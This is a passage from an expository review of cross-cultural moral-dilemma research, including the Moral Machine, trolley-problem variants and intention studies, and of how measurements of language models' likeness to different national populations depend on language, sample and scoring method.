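| Knowledge of the subject | The gap appears with familiar animals but not with invented ones |
| Unfamiliarity with tests | The gap appears even when rule and similarity agree, and it shrinks with practice |
| Habits of reasoning | The gap appears only when rule and similarity conflict, and it survives equal schooling and practice |

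If several causes operate at once, the study would show how much of the gap each explains. Tasks that need few words would help with the third cause. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, for example, American and Tsimane' children watched an experimenter sort coloured balls into bins and then continued the pattern without instructions or feedback.

Each person should also answer many related problems, so that researchers can tell someone who follows a different rule from someone who follows the same rule carelessly. The results should include how often each group gave each answer, and how much those frequencies differ between random halves of the same group. If two countries differ no more than two halves of one country do, either can serve as the reference for those problems. A model can't closely match both countries if they differ much more than that.

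## How far populations differ on unfamiliar moral dilemmas

Several teams have put the same moral dilemmas to people in many countries, and the largest set of answers comes from an online game.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it can't avoid killing someone. In one scenario, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions by about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. The site was available in ten languages.

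A session consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, the player chooses which of two groups of one to five characters lives. One dilemma is completely random. The other 12 test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The software also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so players almost never see the same one twice. Some will know the general idea, but they can't have learned answers to the particular cases.

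Because several attributes change at once, one choice doesn't show which of them mattered. Awad and colleagues separated them with a statistic called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the chance of being spared that one attribute causes, averaged over the other attributes. For age,

AMCE = average of [P(spared | young, other attributes) − P(spared | old, other attributes)]

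Worldwide, when players chose between a young group and an old one, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the old. Players spare exactly one group, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They therefore spared the young (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 74.5% of the time and the old 25.5% of the time.

Players could spare the young in 74.5% of cases because everyone does so about three-quarters of the time, depending on the circumstances, or because 49% of players always do and the rest ignore age. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 74.5% of people prefer to save the young.

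The strongest worldwide preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured women, athletic people and people of high status, though less strongly. Whether a group was inside the car made very little difference. Nearly half a million players filled in a survey about themselves. None of the six characteristics the researchers examined (age, sex, education, income, politics and religion) reversed a preference. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly.

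### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 that had at least 100 respondents. The numbers were very uneven, ranging from 101 to 448,125. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and then standardized them:

z = (country's AMCE − average across countries) / standard deviation across countries

A score of 1 means a country's preference is one standard deviation stronger than average. The researchers used all nine scores to measure the distance between countries. Starting with each country as its own group, they repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added least to the variation within groups. This produced three large clusters.

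The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, with the Scandinavian countries close together inside it. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. The names match geography only roughly, but the clusters broadly match an existing map of world cultures. The clusters also reappeared when the researchers used only answers from people who saw the pictures but didn't open the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain them.

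The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than the other two clusters, and stronger preferences for sparing women and physically fit people. All three clusters had about the same weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and about the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally.

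Although the clusters barely differed in how they treated pedestrians who crossed illegally, players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of them. Players in countries with more economic inequality treated people of high and low status more unequally. Players in countries that researchers class as individualistic had a stronger preference for saving more lives, while those in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young.

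Cultural distance here measures how much two countries' answers to the World Values Survey differ. Across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States had a rank correlation of 0.49 with distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences, so people in culturally distant countries tend to answer the dilemmas less like Americans. But cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the countries' ranks (0.49² = 0.24), and it would often mislead someone predicting a particular country's answers.

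### Who played and what they could choose

Players chose to visit the site, and they don't represent their countries. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want, but they reply that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been nearly impossible. When they reweighted the American players to match the US population by sex, age, income and education, every effect kept its direction and order except the small effect of being inside the car. They also argue that meaningless data wouldn't match known cultural groups and economic statistics so well. The players probably also resemble the people most likely to buy a driverless car early, which would make them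 a reasonable reference population for a manufacturer.

These replies give good reason to think the game measured something real, but less reason to think it measured whole populations. The reweighting covered only one country and couldn't correct for whatever leads only some people to play a game about car crashes. If online players outside the West are more like Americans than their neighbours are, as in the study of rhythm perception, the Moral Machine understates how much populations differ.

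The game also didn't let players answer that a car should ignore people's age, sex and status, although some people think it should. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. Bigman and Gray objected to the game's forced choices in 2020, and when they offered people the option of equal treatment, most chose it.

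The 2018 paper contains a partial answer. Players could follow any rule they liked, such as always letting the car continue straight ahead. Because the software decides at random which group is in the car's path, a player who followed this rule would spare the young and the old equally often and add nothing to the age effect. No player's effect can exceed 1, so an average of 0.49 requires at least 49% of the decisions to come from players who took age into account.

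Many people may want a self-driving car to treat everyone equally and still choose to save a child if they have to pick someone. The Moral Machine measures only the second preference. Researchers have since given these dilemmas to language models, and for a fair comparison, a model must have the same options that the people had.

### How large the differences between countries are

Standardized scores can make small differences look large. Suppose countries' age effects average 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure). A country with a z-score of −1 would have an effect of 0.45. It would look clearly different from the average country on a chart of z-scores, but its players would spare the young 72.5% of the time instead of 74.5%. Standardizing also gives all nine attributes equal weight in the distance between countries, even attributes on which they hardly differ.

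Awad and colleagues also plotted unstandardized effects for individual countries. The axes of those plots show roughly how much the effects vary between countries. Adding 1 to an effect and dividing the sum by 2 gives the share of choices it implies.

| Preference | Approximate range of country effects | Share of choices this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group over smaller | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
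| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| High status over low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.1 to 0.4 | 55% to 70% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |

The countries at opposite ends of these ranges differ by about 10 to 15 percentage points, and most pairs differ by less. This is much less than the 31-point gap on the bracket task, although the Moral Machine had no participants like the Tsimane'.

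Some of the spread is also due to chance. If 101 players each completed one session, their country would supply about 202 dilemmas that focus on age. With so few, chance alone would typically move the country's age effect by about 0.06, nearly a third of the range. The clusters can't be entirely due to chance, because chance wouldn't sort countries by culture. But the figures for a country with so few players are weak evidence of how closely a model matches it.

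### Three versions of the trolley problem

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode, with three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. In Switch, he diverts it to a side track, where it kills one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, he pushes a large person off a bridge into its path.

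In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

This result is stronger than what earlier work found. The *Many Labs 2* replications had enough data to compare Switch with Loop in 19 countries. According to Awad and colleagues, 17 showed the expected difference, but it was statistically significant in only 11. The other two showed a difference in the opposite direction that was small enough to be due to chance, and their samples had a median of only 39 people per scenario.

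Countries differed much more in how willing people were to sacrifice someone than in how they ranked the Switch, Loop and Footbridge dilemmas. The gap between Switch and Loop was about the same size in all the countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied between countries, especially among those with the most data. If those differences were only noise, they would have been smaller in larger samples.

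Americans were much more willing to sacrifice the one person than people in China or Japan. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Earlier studies often compared just these countries, so they probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. A test that judged whether a model was "Western" by comparing it with one American sample and one Chinese sample would have the same problem.

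Awad and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research has found that people trust someone less if he endorses the sacrifice. That loss of trust would hurt him more in a place where he can't easily replace his friends. In the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice in Switch (0.67), Loop (0.56) and Footbridge (0.64). The pattern came mainly from the Asian countries, and the reported statistics imply that there were only six of those, so the evidence for this explanation is weak, though it is plausible.

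The sample had the same weakness as the main game's. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in the survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues argue that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The objection is fair, since people in all 42 countries could have learned similar norms about physical violence. For choosing a reference population, however, it doesn't matter where the order comes from as long as it holds in the populations of interest.

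### Personal force and harm as a means

Switch and Footbridge differ in two ways. In Footbridge, the person acting uses their own strength against the victim, and the victim's death is the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. Greene and colleagues separated these factors in 2009 by testing other versions of the dilemma. In one, flipping a switch drops the large man from the bridge, so his death is still the means but nobody pushes him. People objected most when both factors were present.

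Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each participant judged one version of the trolley dilemma and a matching story about a speedboat, rating the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

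The study reported its evidence as Bayes factors, which state how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted only values above 10 as strong evidence. In all three clusters, it found strong evidence that people judged the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force or used a death as a means.

The evidence was less consistent on whether the two factors reinforce each other. For the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factors were:

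| Cluster | Only people unfamiliar with such dilemmas | Familiar people included |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 150 billion | over 10²⁹ |
| Southern | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Eastern | 0.6 | 2.9 |

A Bayes factor of 0.6 barely favours either the presence or the absence of the interaction, so it isn't evidence that the effect is absent in the East. The Southern cluster also had only 690 usable participants of the 1,800 planned. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster too. In the speedboat story, the evidence was strong only in the West. More participants in the Eastern and Southern clusters found the dilemmas confusing, and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans. Part of the apparent cultural difference may therefore come from how well people understood the question.

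In the second experiment, 9,844 people passed every check on the trolley dilemma except unfamiliarity with dilemmas of this kind, which only 3,984 of them also passed, according to a phys.org summary of the results. About 60% had therefore seen such dilemmas before, even though the researchers had asked laboratories not to recruit philosophy students. This makes a famous trolley problem a poor test of how educated people respond to unfamiliar dilemmas, and probably a poor test for any model that has read about it.

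Bago and colleagues call the effect of personal force "culturally universal" but limit the claim to the cultures they tested. Most of their participants were young, educated internet users. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, where people were less inclined than Canadians to accept harming someone for the greater good. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, however, reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua. Small communities evidently don't all differ from Western samples in the same direction, so shifting a Western baseline one way would not correct it for all of them.

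### Accidents and excuses in ten societies

In Western law and everyday life, people judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. Psychologists had widely assumed that people everywhere do the same. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this with 322 people in ten societies (*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, 2016). Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, including the Hadza, the Himba and the Tsimane'. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a traditional rural community that the researchers class as Western.

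Participants heard short stories in which a character hit someone, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the character acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

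Across all the societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. But the effect varied greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa, a Pacific island. Participants generally considered poisoning a well the most harmful act, but whether someone had done it on purpose made little or no difference to how harshly the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa judged it.

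The researchers also asked about excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence and necessity, such as hitting someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire, greatly reduced blame in virtually every society. Insanity and honest mistakes greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles but did not reduce it on Yasawa. No society accepted the excuse that the attacker sincerely believed hitting weak people was good for them.

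Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society give some weight to a person's reasons for acting, but that how much weight, and for which acts, varies between societies. They conjecture that the Western pattern may be a fairly recent product of cultural evolution. In the wider region that includes Yasawa, researchers have described norms against speculating about other people's reasons. Such norms could affect what participants were willing to say as well as what they thought.

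In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, Dan Sperber, who with Baumard had earlier questioned comparisons based on economic games, criticizes the study for "many serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". Sample size is one reason for caution. Each society had about 32 participants, who each heard four stories, so the comparison between deliberate and unintended poisoning in one society rests on about 16 people on each side. The finding that intentions matter less in some places is much safer than any ranking of the ten societies.

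People in Los Angeles and elsewhere consider intentions in some moral judgments but not in all. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere sometimes judge only by actions and outcomes. In Los Angeles, for example, a driver who speeds without noticing the limit still gets a ticket.

Bago and colleagues found an effect of intention in all three clusters, which is compatible with the results above because the two studies used the word "intention" differently and tested very different people. In Bago and colleagues' dilemmas, the agent always acts deliberately, and the dilemmas differ in whether the death is his means or a side effect. Barrett and colleagues' stories often differ in whether the agent meant to act at all. A study of students and internet users in 45 countries could find an effect of intention and still miss the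 populations where the most familiar form of it is weak.

### Which judgments recur, vary or reverse

The most consistent preferences across populations are comparisons between two cases. People consider diverting a trolley better than pushing a man in front of it, and hitting in self-defence better than hitting without an excuse. In the Moral Machine, players in all the countries plotted preferred to spare more lives and to spare the young. All of these preferences vary in strength, and the role of intention varies so much that it sometimes can't be detected. None of the four large studies found a strong preference in one population and its clear opposite in another. Among the Moral Machine's attributes, sex comes closest to an exception, since players preferred to spare women in nearly all countries.

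Populations can reach opposite verdicts on a single case even when they rank the cases the same way. On average, 51% of people in a country would push the man off the footbridge. Countries vary considerably around that average, so a majority almost certainly approves of pushing him in some countries but not in others. People in both groups of countries would still agree that pushing is worse than flipping the switch. Participants in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa considered hitting someone in self-defence praiseworthy, while those elsewhere mostly considered it neutral or slightly bad.

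Reversals can also occur when two preferences conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers close to the ranges in the Moral Machine, that two countries both prefer to spare the young and both prefer to spare people who cross legally. A dilemma sets young people who are crossing illegally against old people who are crossing legally. If the two effects simply add, the share who spare the young is

0.5 + (age effect − legality effect) / 2

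| Invented data | Age effect | Legality effect | Share sparing the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 0.40 | 0.44 | 48% |
| Country Q | 0.58 | 0.20 | 69% |

The countries differ by 9 percentage points on age alone and 12 on legality alone, but by 21 on this dilemma, where their majorities choose opposite groups. A researcher who compared only the average effects would conclude that the two countries always lean the same way. A model that matched country P's answers would save the old slightly more than half the time, and most people in country Q would disagree with it.

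## How a model's measured likeness to people changes with the population

When researchers swap one population for another, a model's distance from people can change because the new population answers differently, or because the researchers have translated the question and the model answers the translation differently. Some studies change only the population and others also change the language, so their results are harder to compare than they look.

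### Survey answers from 65 nations

The best-known evidence comes from *Which Humans?*, in which Atari and colleagues gave GPT, OpenAI's language model, the questions of the World Values Survey, which covers matters such as religion, family, trust and politics. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question so that the model, like a country, would have a spread of answers. The human answers came from 94,278 people in 65 nations, mostly through face-to-face interviews at home. The survey uses nationally representative samples of adults, which are a much better guide to a country than crowdworkers or Moral Machine players.

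Atari and colleagues grouped countries with similar answers, using the 262 variables left after cleaning the data. They found GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Each country's likeness score was the correlation between its people's average answers and GPT's across all the variables. In the 49 countries that also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between likeness and distance was −0.70, so GPT tended to resemble people less the more they differed culturally from Americans.

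Atari and colleagues overstate this result in their abstract. They write that likeness "declines rapidly" away from WEIRD populations, but a correlation measures how closely the countries follow a line, not how steep the line is. They also present the −0.70 correlation as a result about cognitive tasks, although it comes from questions about values and attitudes.

It is also unclear which model Atari and colleagues tested. The main text calls it only "GPT", mentions some initial trials with ChatGPT, and describes GPT-4 as the latest version. They released the paper in September 2023 on PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint site. It was still a preprint when *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cited it.

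### How much of the correlation follows from the method

The cultural distances also come from the World Values Survey, a use that Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) mention, so the correlation is partly circular. If GPT always gave the average American answer, its likeness to Pakistan would be America's likeness to Pakistan, which is roughly what cultural distance measures. The correlation would then be close to −1 by construction.

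A hypothetical example shows how little we can learn from the correlation. Suppose 80% of Americans agree with a statement, while 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% agree in four other countries. In the table, a smaller gap between the model and a country means greater likeness.

| Share of the model's answers that agree (invented) | Gap from Americans | Gap from the most distant country | Correlation between likeness and distance from the United States |
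|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 points | 40 points | −1.00 |
| 75% | 5 points | 35 points | −0.97 |
| 95% | 15 points | 55 points | −1.00 |
| 60% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| 40% | 40 points | 0 points | +1.00 |

Any model near the American end gives a strongly negative correlation. So does the model that agrees 95% of the time, although it falls outside the human range and is 15 points from the closest country. The correlation of −0.70 therefore indicates that GPT was towards the American end of the differences between countries. The grouping of countries had already suggested this, so the correlation isn't a second piece of evidence for the same conclusion.

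GPT was not necessarily close to Americans. When Atari and colleagues condensed the survey into fewer underlying dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth. They conclude that it differs from human populations in general, but that its nearest neighbours are WEIRD populations.

Still, GPT could have come out in the middle of the range or near Ethiopia. Likeness also rose with national income per person (a correlation of 0.85), the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85) and the share of people online (0.69). None of these measures comes from survey answers, so the pattern doesn't depend on the circular measure. They probably aren't three separate confirmations, because rich countries also tend to be more developed and have more people online. If anything, they suggest that GPT resembled people in rich countries generally rather than Americans in particular.

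A simple check would be to repeat the calculation with each country's average answers in place of GPT's. If Uruguay's or Germany's answers also gave about −0.70, the figure would not indicate anything specifically American.

Later models show a similar pattern. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, using the same survey. All five gave answers resembling those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Zhou and colleagues also found that models from several developers were closer to countries that are more WEIRD, though for some models this tendency was weak.

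### Pairing words and describing the average person

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT the triad task, which doesn't use the survey. In this task, a person sees three things and says which two are most closely related. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person might pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Earlier research had found that WEIRD participants choose the category pairing more often.

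Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times and compared its average with those of 31 human populations. GPT's average was closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This supports the survey result with data on how people sort things rather than what they value.

But the human samples are much weaker than the survey's. Apart from the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America whom researchers interviewed individually, everyone did the task on a website, yourmorals.org. As with the Moral Machine's players, such samples may understate how far GPT is from most people in their countries. An average can also hide differences between triads, since GPT and a Dutch sample could each choose the category 70% of the time but on different triads.

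In another task, people complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD participants tend to mention personal qualities, such as being athletic, while people elsewhere more often mention family relationships and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT how "an average person" might complete the sentences, and it mostly gave personal qualities. They reasonably present this as evidence about how GPT represents people, but it doesn't directly test likeness because the human participants described themselves rather than an average person.

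### Crash dilemmas and one world average

Early studies of language models on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas varied the model and kept the human population fixed. In 2023, Takemoto compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the game's worldwide results. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models. Each model chose between two outcomes in 5,000 to 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers calculated the model's average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes, then the straight-line distance between those nine numbers and the human ones.

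The GPT-4 versions came closest to the human results, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models were nearly as close, at 0.7 to 0.8, while the smallest Gemma 2 models were about 2.0 away. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54).

Updates didn't reliably bring models closer to people. GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4, and the distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

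Many models favoured the same options as people but chose them much more often. GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. It therefore spared the favoured side more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models' emphasis on saving more lives comes from Western values in their training data. Western text may well have contributed, but the models aren't simply reproducing the preferences of Western players. The country effects for saving more lives ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, so GPT-4's preference was stronger than that of any country plotted.

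Comparing a model with a single world average can show this kind of exaggeration, but not whether the model is closer to one population than another. A model at a distance of 0.7 from the average could be 0.6 from one country and 0.8 from another.

### Crash dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared models with people country by country. They wrote 460 crash dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. Each dilemma appeared twice in each language, with the order of its two groups swapped, which made 98,440 items. To make the models choose, the researchers had them complete an answer that began "it should save".

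For each model, they calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between these six rates and the human ones:

misalignment score = √ Σ (p_human − p_model)²

The score is 0 when all six rates match and √6, or about 2.45, when every rate differs by the maximum of 1. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.6 / √6 ≈ 0.245, or 24.5 percentage points, on each preference. The human answers are grouped by country and the model's by language, so Jin and colleagues weighted each country's languages by number of speakers.

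Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had overall scores below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini had the highest, and therefore worst, score, mainly because its answers were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it chose to spare humans over pets every time.

These scores aren't on the same scale as Takemoto's distances. His distances use nine AMCEs, and a difference of 0.2 between two AMCEs is only 10 percentage points in how often someone spares a group. A distance of 0.6 in his study therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 points, less than half the gap that the same number represents in the multilingual study. The ranking of models also differed, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 among the closest to people in one study and near the middle in the other.

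### Why a coin toss gets a good score

The misalignment score heavily penalizes strong preferences, even when they agree with the human majority. The table compares two imaginary models with approximate human rates, calculated from the rounded AMCEs in bin Ahmad and Takemoto.

| Preference | People worldwide | Coin toss | Always sparing the favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 50% | 100% |
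| More lives over fewer | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Young over old | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| High status over low | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Fit over less fit | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Women over men | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| Misalignment score | 0 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The coin toss has no preferences, yet it would score better than 16 of the 19 models. The other imaginary model shares all six human preferences but scores worse than the coin toss. It loses most on sex and fitness, where people are almost evenly divided. In the real results, the preference about sex was also most closely related to a model's overall score.

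This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a model that always saves women does differ from people who are nearly indifferent. But a low score doesn't show that a model has learned human preferences. The dilemmas appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first group listed would spare each group half the time and get the same score as the coin toss.

The best models weren't simply guessing. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets. When Jin and colleagues reworded dilemmas in five ways for Llama 3 8B and 70B, the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions 76% of the time. But some data are missing because models sometimes refused to choose, especially between men and women. Newer models refused more often.

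For most models, the misalignment score was not significantly related to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It scored similarly in languages with few speakers, such as Luxembourgish (0.37) and Maltese (0.57).

### Why the survey and the crash dilemmas seem to disagree

*Which Humans?* found that GPT tended to resemble people less in countries culturally further from the United States, while the multilingual study found no disadvantage for less widely spoken languages. The studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

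| | *Which Humans?* | Multilingual trolley study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 262 variables about values and attitudes | Six preferences in crash dilemmas |
| Language of the prompts | English, in the examples quoted | 107 languages |
| Possible predictor of likeness | Cultural distance, wealth and internet use | Number of speakers |
| People | Representative national samples | Visitors to a game website |

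The number of speakers is a poor measure of cultural distance. Icelandic has few speakers, but Iceland is a rich Western country. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers in a country much poorer than the West. Likeness could therefore fall steadily with cultural distance and still have no relationship with the number of speakers. Jin and colleagues also mapped their scores and saw no strong link with a country's level of development. That comes closer to testing the WEIRD pattern, but judging a link from a map is weaker evidence than calculating it.

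How much a model's likeness to people varies by country also depends on the questions, because people in different countries disagree much less about crashes than about some of the survey's topics. In the Moral Machine, the most extreme countries differ by about 10 to 15 percentage points on a given preference. On the survey question about whether a man may beat his wife, New Zealand and Tajikistan differed by 68 points. Most models were at least 24.5 points from people on a typical crash preference. A model that far from everyone will be about equally far from each country, so its measured likeness can't vary much with the country chosen.

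The Moral Machine's sample of mostly young, educated internet users probably narrows the differences between countries further.

Translation also affects the scores. If a model gave the same answers in every language, its scores for two countries could differ by no more than the distance between those countries. Llama 3.1 70B's scores in Luxembourgish and Spanish differ by 0.31. For differences between people alone to explain that gap, the two groups would have to differ by about 13 points on a typical preference, about as much as the most extreme countries do. So some of the gap probably comes from the model answering differently in the two languages.

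That makes it hard to tell which people a model resembles. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the model's answers in each language with the answers of people in every country. If the model's Spanish answers matched Luxembourgers' answers better than its Luxembourgish ones did, the prompt language would be changing the answers in some way other than bringing them closer to those of its speakers.

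### The survey in local languages

The WEIRD pattern may exist because researchers mostly questioned models in English. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o Mini, which had the worst score on the crash dilemmas. They used 13 items from the World Values Survey and a related European survey, which ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, bribery and euthanasia are on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model about each action ten times in every language the surveys had used and averaged the answers.

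The model's answers varied between languages, but even in local languages they matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. English prompts therefore can't fully explain the pattern. The choice of questions, predictor and human sample probably explains more of the disagreement with the crash dilemma results.

Vicario and colleagues also found that the model understated how much WEIRD and other countries differ from each other, mainly because its answers on personal and bioethical matters such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. Almost everywhere, it condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar acts more severely than people did. But its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. A researcher who used only one of these topics could conclude that the model understates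 cultural differences or that it exaggerates them, depending on the topic.

Language is also a crude way to represent a country. The model gives Argentina and Chile the same answers because both surveys were in Spanish, and most of its answers for Kenya come from English prompts. The method itself therefore causes some of the missing variation between countries. The study also covers only 13 items and one small model from 2024, although Vicario and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could repeat it on newer models.

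### Asking a model to answer as people in one country

Another approach is to tell the model which people to imitate. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* tested this by naming a country's culture in the prompt, which brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to people's survey answers in 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

Dao-Sy and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on the crash dilemmas. For each of 20 countries, they wrote four personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to answer as. Three represented young, middle-aged and older adults, and one represented the country as a whole. All four used data from the World Values Survey. The method, called DISCA, works as follows:

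1. The model considers a dilemma in the country's language, once without a persona and once with each of the four.
2. A program measures how strongly the model favours one option in each case.
3. It moves the model's answer towards the average of the four personas, with small adjustments.
4. It then pulls the answer towards the average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

The program never sees how people in the country answered the dilemmas. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested it on seven models that anyone can download. It reduced the average misalignment score by 10% to 24% for six of them and by 3% for the smallest. These are the results for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

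| Method | Average misalignment score across 20 countries |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.454 |
| Description of the country's values in the prompt | 0.452 |
| Several personas in the prompt | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Other results from the same paper count against the conclusion that the model had become more like the people of each country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave two models personas from the wrong country, the scores barely worsened. The smaller model's scores worsened by at most 0.003, compared with an improvement from DISCA of about 0.09. The larger model's worsened by about 0.02, but its improvement from DISCA depended on which unadjusted run they used for comparison.

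Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model's decisions less extreme, which helps for any country. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that the score rewards less extreme decisions, and averaging several personas tends to produce them. The adjustment can therefore bring a model closer to every country at once without making it reflect how the countries differ.

The score can be misleading. For example, DISCA reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.849 to 0.668, a large improvement but still worse than the coin toss in the earlier example. Even after the adjustment, the strengths of the model's six preferences had almost no correlation (−0.01) with people's. Dao-Sy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model sparing the larger group less often than people did.

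The same model was among the closer ones to people in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison but the furthest of the seven in Dao-Sy and colleagues' study. The two teams asked for answers differently, and Dao-Sy and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model in 20 countries' languages. A model's reported likeness to people can evidently depend as much on how researchers question it as on which people they choose.

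### Comprehension when people agree

On some problems, people in different countries give nearly the same answers, so any change in likeness must come from the model. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models understood short sentences in 12 languages. For example, participants read that John deceived Mary and that "Lucy was deceived by Mary", then said whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the 40 questions into each language, which should be more reliable than machine translation.

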